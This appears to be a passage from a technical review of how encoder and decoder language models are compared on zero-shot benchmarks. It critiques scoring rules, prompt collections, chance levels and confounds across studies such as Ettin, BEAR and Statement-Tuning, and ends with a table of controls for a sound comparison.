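Most of RoBERTa's lead over GPT-3 came from the scoring rule, since dividing GPT-3's probabilities by the prior shrinks the gap from 11.9 points to 2.6. The remaining lead depends on the choice of tests. If the five review tests count as one, GPT-3 leads 66.3% to 64.0%. Min and colleagues, however, think it likely that reading in both directions plays a vital role in RoBERTa's win over larger models, which they call "perhaps surprising."

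RoBERTa's score also depends on its prompt. When classifying sentences as subjective or objective, it scored 51.4% with Gao and colleagues' prompt and 67.6% with the templates and label words that Min and colleagues used. This 16-point difference is larger than the average gap between RoBERTa and GPT-3 under either scoring rule.

The paper's own model, NPM, starts from RoBERTa-large's parameters and fills a blank with a phrase from a collection of text. It averaged 76.4% on the nine tests and beat GPT-3 on LAMA's facts, even when GPT-3 had retrieved passages to read. This comparison is weak evidence about stored knowledge, because NPM looks for its answers in Wikipedia. When Min and colleagues removed the keyword search that narrows Wikipedia to three passages, NPM's score on T-REx fell from 34.5% to 16.1%.

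### How the prompt collection affects an architecture's rank

Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) removed some of these differences in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* by training their own models on 168 billion tokens of the same web text. They trained encoder-decoders, which read the prompt in both directions and then write the answer from left to right, as Flan-T5 does. They also trained ordinary decoders and modified decoders that read the prompt in both directions. They left out encoder-only models like BERT.

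The team tested every model with two collections of prompts. The first was copied from the GPT-3 evaluation and had one prompt for each of about 30 datasets. GPT-3's developers had tuned the wording by hand to suit that model. Most of these prompts present the task as ordinary text to continue, without explaining it. The second collection had several prompts for each of 11 datasets. Its many contributors wrote it for T0, an encoder-decoder model, and aimed for natural and varied wording.

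| Model, before any tuning | GPT-3 collection (%) | T0 collection (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoder | 44.2 | 42.4 |
| Decoder that reads the prompt in both directions | 43.5 | 41.8 |
| Encoder-decoder | 39.9 | 41.7 |
| Random guessing | 32.9 | 41.7 |

The ordinary decoder leads the encoder-decoder by 4.3 points with the first collection and by 0.7 with the second, the T0 collection. The lead is smaller with T0 because of another floor effect, since every model scores close to chance there.

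On the datasets that the collections share, the GPT-3 prompts did better than the average T0 prompt for every model, and the difference was largest for ordinary decoders without tuning. The effect of prompt style therefore depended on the model, as in the invented example, although the styles here were GPT-3 and T0 prompts rather than blanks and questions.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless attribute the decoders' advantage on the GPT-3 collection to its datasets. When they used the GPT-3 prompts throughout, the advantage was much larger on the datasets that the T0 collection lacks. Much of it came from LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage, a task very similar to a decoder's training. This control shows that the choice of datasets matters, but it can't rule out an effect of the prompts because they stayed the same.

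The zero-shot ranking of architectures reversed after the team tuned every model on the same large set of tasks. The best model was now an encoder-decoder first trained to restore masked stretches of text. The table leaves out models with this training because they can't answer ordinary prompts without tuning.

Another experiment helps separate the effects of reading direction and training task. The team took an ordinary decoder, let it read in both directions and trained it to restore masked text for 51 billion tokens. After tuning, this model did clearly better than a decoder trained on next-token prediction for the same number of tokens. Letting an ordinary decoder read in both directions only during tuning made no meaningful difference. Training on masked text seems to have mattered more than two-way reading alone.

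The two studies leave different things uncontrolled:

| | RoBERTa and GPT-3 | Wang and colleagues' models |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 354 million and 175 billion parameters | 4.8 billion for decoders, 11 billion for encoder-decoders |
| Training data | Different texts | Same text, but masked training gives practice on about 18% of the tokens and next-token training on all |
| Tuning | None | None at first, then the same for every model |
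| Prompts | Templates from one earlier paper for RoBERTa, results from another for GPT-3 | One collection tuned for GPT-3, one written for an encoder-decoder |
| Scoring | Label words for RoBERTa, two continuation rules for GPT-3 | One prompt per dataset in one collection, the median of several in the other |

The encoder-decoders have twice as many layers because Wang and colleagues matched computation instead of the number of parameters. Each token passes through only half of an encoder-decoder, so matching both is impossible.

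### Ranking complete statements

A tester can avoid both the blank and the question by having each model rank complete statements. BEAR, the test of factual knowledge for encoders and decoders, works this way, and Ploner, Wiland and colleagues (2025), in *LM-PUB-QUIZ*, describe a program that runs it. For the capital of Uganda, the program inserts every capital on BEAR's list into the same template:

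> The capital of Uganda is Kampala.
> The capital of Uganda is Thimphu.
> The capital of Uganda is Buenos Aires.

The BEAR benchmark turns each possible answer to a fact into a full statement, then scores the statements by log-probability for decoders and pseudo-log-likelihood for encoders. The model gets the fact right if the true statement scores highest. Answers can have any number of tokens and appear anywhere in the sentence, so encoders can be tested on answers such as "Buenos Aires". The standard version has 7,731 facts from 60 relations. Within each relation, each answer is correct about equally often, so a model gains little by favouring one of them.

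Mistral-7B matched 98% of places to the right continent, GPT-2 62% and RoBERTa-base 45%, averaged over three templates. Random guessing among the six continents would give 17%. RoBERTa leaned towards South America and Antarctica, and the two decoders towards Europe. GPT-2 and RoBERTa-base are about the same size and ranked the same statements, so their scores are easier to compare than one score from filling in a blank and another from answering a question. However, they were trained on different texts, and one relation is weak evidence about facts in general.

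A model's BEAR score depends partly on its training text. Ploner and colleagues further trained RoBERTa and GPT-2 on scientific abstracts, old books or Wikipedia articles. Wikipedia raised the scores most, probably because BEAR's facts come from Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database. A model with more Wikipedia in its training text would have an advantage on BEAR whatever its architecture.

Encoders and decoders also use different evidence to score statements, even when they rank the same statements by the same decision rule. As in Dou and Peng's test, the answer affects the scores of the words before it only in an encoder. If "Kampala" makes "Uganda" more probable, only the encoder's score for the statement rises.

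Ploner and colleagues also compared ranking with [MASK] filling on a single model. They trained BERT on scientific abstracts in five stages, each covering two fields, and measured how much of its original T-REx score it kept. BERT seemed to forget far more with [MASK] filling than with ranking. By the end of training, its top three words for "The native language of Marie Curie is [MASK]" were "considered", "discussed" and "presented". These words suit a scientific abstract, but they don't show that BERT had lost the link between Curie and Polish.

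Some of the difference between the two measures, though, comes from their different chance levels. A model that starts at 60% on a ranking test where guessing gives 10% can lose all the knowledge being tested and still keep a sixth of its score. If the model instead has to fill blanks from a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, its score can fall to almost zero.

### The same prompt with two readouts

In *UltraBERT*, Park, Lee and Kang (2026) gave an encoder and a decoder the same multiple-choice prompts, which contain a question, lettered options and the word "Answer:". They compared the probabilities of the option letters at a [MASK] added to the end of the prompt for the encoder, and as the next token for the decoder. Both models use the same tokenizer, so the tokens match too.

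Park and colleagues compared a 1.3-billion-parameter encoder from the UltraBERT project with SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter decoder. UltraBERT itself is a pair of smaller encoders for classification and search. The researchers tested the 1.3-billion-parameter encoder and SmolLM2 at several points in their pretraining, on six tests that include MMLU, ARC and CommonsenseQA. They tested each version untuned with five solved examples in the prompt, and then zero-shot after instruction tuning on about 480,000 short-answer examples from FLAN.

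| | Untuned, five examples | Tuned, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Accuracy rose with more pretraining | Accuracy levelled off |
| Decoder | Accuracy rose, with one rapid jump | Accuracy kept rising |

Park and colleagues conclude that encoders have an upper limit that more pretraining can't raise. Later versions of the encoder beat earlier ones before tuning, but tuning removed most of that advantage. The later pretraining had probably taught the encoder something that tuning could teach just as well, such as familiarity with lettered questions. Park and colleagues attribute the untuned encoder's ability to recognise the format to instruction data, which made up about 2.5% of the pretraining text. The decoder's later versions stayed ahead after tuning, so their extra pretraining had added something that the tuning examples couldn't replace.

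This reading is tentative because the two models differ in size, training text and training method. The "before" and "after" scores also aren't directly comparable, since the number of solved examples changed along with the tuning. The limit may also depend on how the team trained this encoder. They hid 30% of the tokens, but found in other experiments that hiding fewer gives better results on classification. For example, after further training on each task in GLUE, a set of language tests, an encoder of the same size averaged 91.8 when they had hidden 15% of the tokens and 90.7 when they had hidden 50%.

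### Ettin's matched pairs

In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) controlled for size, data and recipe by training encoders and decoders in pairs, called the Ettin models. The two models in a pair differ only in the training task and in whether they read in one direction or both. The models range from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. Most trained on about 2 trillion tokens, and the largest on a third of that.

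The team tested the pairs zero-shot on ten tasks designed for decoders. To generate text with an encoder, they put three [MASK] markers and an end marker after the prompt, had the model fill in the first [MASK], and repeated the process. Encoders are bad at predicting where a text should end, so the team had to adjust this procedure for two tasks. The decoders scored higher on average at every size, by 1.3 points for the smallest pair and 8.3 for the largest.

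Almost two thirds of the 8.3 points come from two tasks. On TriviaQA, where the model has to write the answer, the largest decoder scored 29.3% and the encoder 7.6%. On SciQ, a school science test, the decoder scored 93.8% and the encoder 64.5%. The paper says encoders do better than decoders on SciQ, but two columns seem to be swapped in the decoders' rows of its detailed results, judging by a separate table of decoder results.

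Weller and colleagues also converted each finished model into the other type. They trained the encoder further on next-token prediction and the decoder on masked text, usually for 50 billion tokens. The models with 400 million parameters provide a real two-by-two comparison:

| Test | Encoder (%) | Decoder converted to encoder (%) | Encoder converted to decoder (%) | Decoder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
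| ARC (school science) | 35.6 | 39.7 | 29.9 | 33.6 |
| SciQ (school science) | 65.6 | 70.4 | 92.1 | 91.8 |
| HellaSwag (endings for a passage) | 46.8 | 47.7 | 45.8 | 54.3 |
| TriviaQA (written answers) | 6.4 | 7.7 | 13.3 | 18.3 |
| Average of all ten | 48.2 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 53.1 |

On ARC, the original encoder leads the original decoder by 2.0 points. But the model that began as a decoder leads by 4.1 points when both fill blanks, and by 3.7 when both predict the next token. Filling blanks adds about 6 points to either model's score on this test, which is enough to put the encoder ahead when only the encoder does it.

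The size of the decoder's lead depends on the format, much as in the invented example. Averaged over all ten tests, its usual lead is 4.9 points, but this shrinks to 0.2 when both models fill blanks and to 4.0 when both predict the next token.

The SciQ results are the clearest sign that the way a model is tested can hide much of what it knows. Conversion raised the encoder's score from 65.6% to 92.1%, level with the original decoder. The extra training added only 2.5% to the number of tokens the encoder had processed and used a mix of text it had already trained on, so it is unlikely to have taught the encoder that much science. The original encoder probably had most of the knowledge it needed for SciQ, but testing it with a row of blanks didn't reveal this.

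However, conversion changes a model's parameters as well as its readout, and it may erase some facts. The converted models also had much less training on their new objective than the originals did. That could explain why the converted encoder stayed far behind on HellaSwag and TriviaQA, so the table doesn't cleanly separate the effects of a model's training history from those of its readout.

When the team trained the models on labelled examples instead of testing them zero-shot, the encoders scored higher than the decoders. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the 400-million-parameter encoder scored 91.3% and the 1-billion-parameter decoder scored 89.9%.

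### Does tuning reveal knowledge or teach the test?

ModernBERT-Large-Instruct looks like a counterexample to the idea that decoders are better at answering questions. Clavié and colleagues tuned it with answer token prediction, their term for hiding only the answer to each task instead of words throughout the text. A special marker just before the [MASK] signals that the answer comes next. They excluded MMLU from the tuning examples and tuned two older encoders the same way.

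| Model | Type | Parameters | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-Large-Instruct | Encoder | 395 million | 43.06 |
| GTE-en-MLM-Large, same tuning | Encoder | 434 million | 36.69 |
| RoBERTa-large, same tuning | Encoder | 355 million | 33.11 |
| SmolLM2-360M | Decoder | 360 million | 35.8 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | Decoder | 500 million | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Decoder | 1.2 billion | 45.83 |

Clavié and colleagues take the result as evidence against the common view that encoders memorise less than decoders. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because the decoders didn't get the same tuning. They also took the scores of the two small decoders from another paper, which may have scored answers differently. The encoder's 7-point lead over SmolLM2-360M could come from the architecture, the training text, the tuning or the scoring.

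The paper also reports that ModernBERT reaches 93% of Llama's performance. Both models' scores include the 25 points they would get by guessing. Above chance, ModernBERT scores 18.1 points and Llama 20.8, so ModernBERT reaches 87% of Llama's performance.

If the tuning examples alone had taught the models to answer MMLU, RoBERTa, an older encoder, should have learned about as much from them as ModernBERT did. It scored 10 points lower, so a good part of ModernBERT's score probably depends on its pretraining. Clavié and colleagues think the gap comes mainly from ModernBERT's larger and more varied training text, with a smaller role for its newer design. The GTE encoder's result supports this, since GTE also has a modern design but was trained on a narrower mix of text, and it scored much closer to RoBERTa than to ModernBERT. However, the three models differ in several ways, so this comparison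 can't establish the cause.

Their paper has no MMLU score for ModernBERT before tuning, so the size of the gain is unknown. Even a large gain could mean that the tuning taught the model to put a letter in the blank or that it taught the model facts, since 20 million examples could do both. A tester could adapt Zhong and colleagues' control for prompt searches by tuning a network with random parameters on the same 20 million examples. Whatever that network scored above chance on MMLU would have to come from the tuning.

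Statement-Tuning needs far fewer examples, so it gives better evidence on this question. In *Enabling Natural Zero-Shot Prompting on Encoder Models via Statement-Tuning*, Elshabrawy, Huang and colleagues (2024) turn each task into true or false statements. For a film review, one statement would call it positive and another negative. They add a new output layer to RoBERTa and train the model to judge whether statements from 16 datasets are true. On a new task, the model rates one statement for each possible answer and chooses the answer whose statement it rates most likely to be true.

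Tuned on 1,000 statements per training dataset, or 16,000 in all, RoBERTa-large averaged 71.1% on seven new datasets. With ten times as many statements, it averaged 73.4%. Sixteen thousand statements can't teach a model much about the world, so most of the information behind these scores must have been in RoBERTa already. The output layer started out untrained, so the model learned to judge statements during tuning, and this ability let it use the knowledge it had stored. Two of the seven datasets cover kinds of task that RoBERTa had practised during tuning, so the results don't purely measure transfer to new kinds of task.

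Elshabrawy and colleagues also report that RoBERTa-large beats Llama 3 70B, a decoder about 200 times its size. This depends almost entirely on one dataset, FigQA, which asks what a metaphor means and offers two interpretations. The figures for RoBERTa-large are from the version with 10,000 statements per dataset:

| | RoBERTa-large, tuned (%) | Llama 3 70B Instruct (%) | Qwen1.5-7B-Chat (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
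| FigQA | 73.0 | 42.0 | 42.1 |
| Average of the other six | 73.4 | 75.2 | 75.7 |
| Average of all seven | 73.4 | 70.5 | 70.9 |

All 12 models that the team compared with RoBERTa scored between 38.7% and 46.9% on FigQA, where guessing would give 50%. Llama 3 70B got the same score as Flan-T5-Small, which has 60 million parameters and is about a thousand times smaller. FigQA is therefore probably not measuring how well these models understand metaphors, and the way they had to answer is a more likely cause of the low scores. Without FigQA, both decoders are ahead of RoBERTa.

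The paper's headline average for RoBERTa-large is 75.3%, which takes the best results across several amounts of tuning data, but the scores in that row average 74.2%. Elshabrawy and colleagues say the overall results were similar when they tuned some of the other models, with 500 million to 13 billion parameters, on the same datasets. That comparison is much fairer than the one with Llama 3 70B, which was too large for them to include.

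### What a sound comparison needs

Each of these controls would have prevented or exposed a problem in one of the studies:

| Control | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Test both models in both formats | Ettin's encoder leads on ARC, but the model that began as a decoder leads whenever the readouts match |
| Try more than one scoring rule | RoBERTa leads GPT-3 by 11.9 points under one rule and 2.6 under another |
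| Use prompts that weren't tuned for one of the models | GPT-3's prompts helped untuned decoders most |
| Match the size and training text | Extra training on Wikipedia raises BEAR scores for encoders and decoders alike |
| Tune both models on the same examples, and test them before and after | ModernBERT's lead over small decoders may come from its tuning |
| Compare every score with chance | Wang and colleagues' models look equally good on the T0 collection because they are all close to guessing |
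| Report each dataset separately | FigQA alone puts a tuned RoBERTa ahead of Llama 3 70B |

None of the studies has all seven, but a tester could combine their methods. The Ettin models and their training text are public, and each encoder-decoder pair already matches in size and data. The tester could give both models in a pair Park and colleagues' lettered prompt, with a [MASK] for the encoder and next-token prediction for the decoder. Both could also rank complete statements, as in BEAR. Testing them in both formats before and after the same instruction tuning would produce eight scores for each dataset. If the decoder led by a similar margin in every setting, the format would be unlikely to explain its lead. If the margin varied across settings, the tester would have to report it separately for each.

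Small models may be too weak for this experiment. Ettin's 1-billion-parameter decoder scored 27.0% on the part of MMLU that Weller and colleagues tested, where guessing gives 25%. On a test that hard, a floor effect would limit the comparison, as it did for the encoders in Ok and Lee's study of prompt order.
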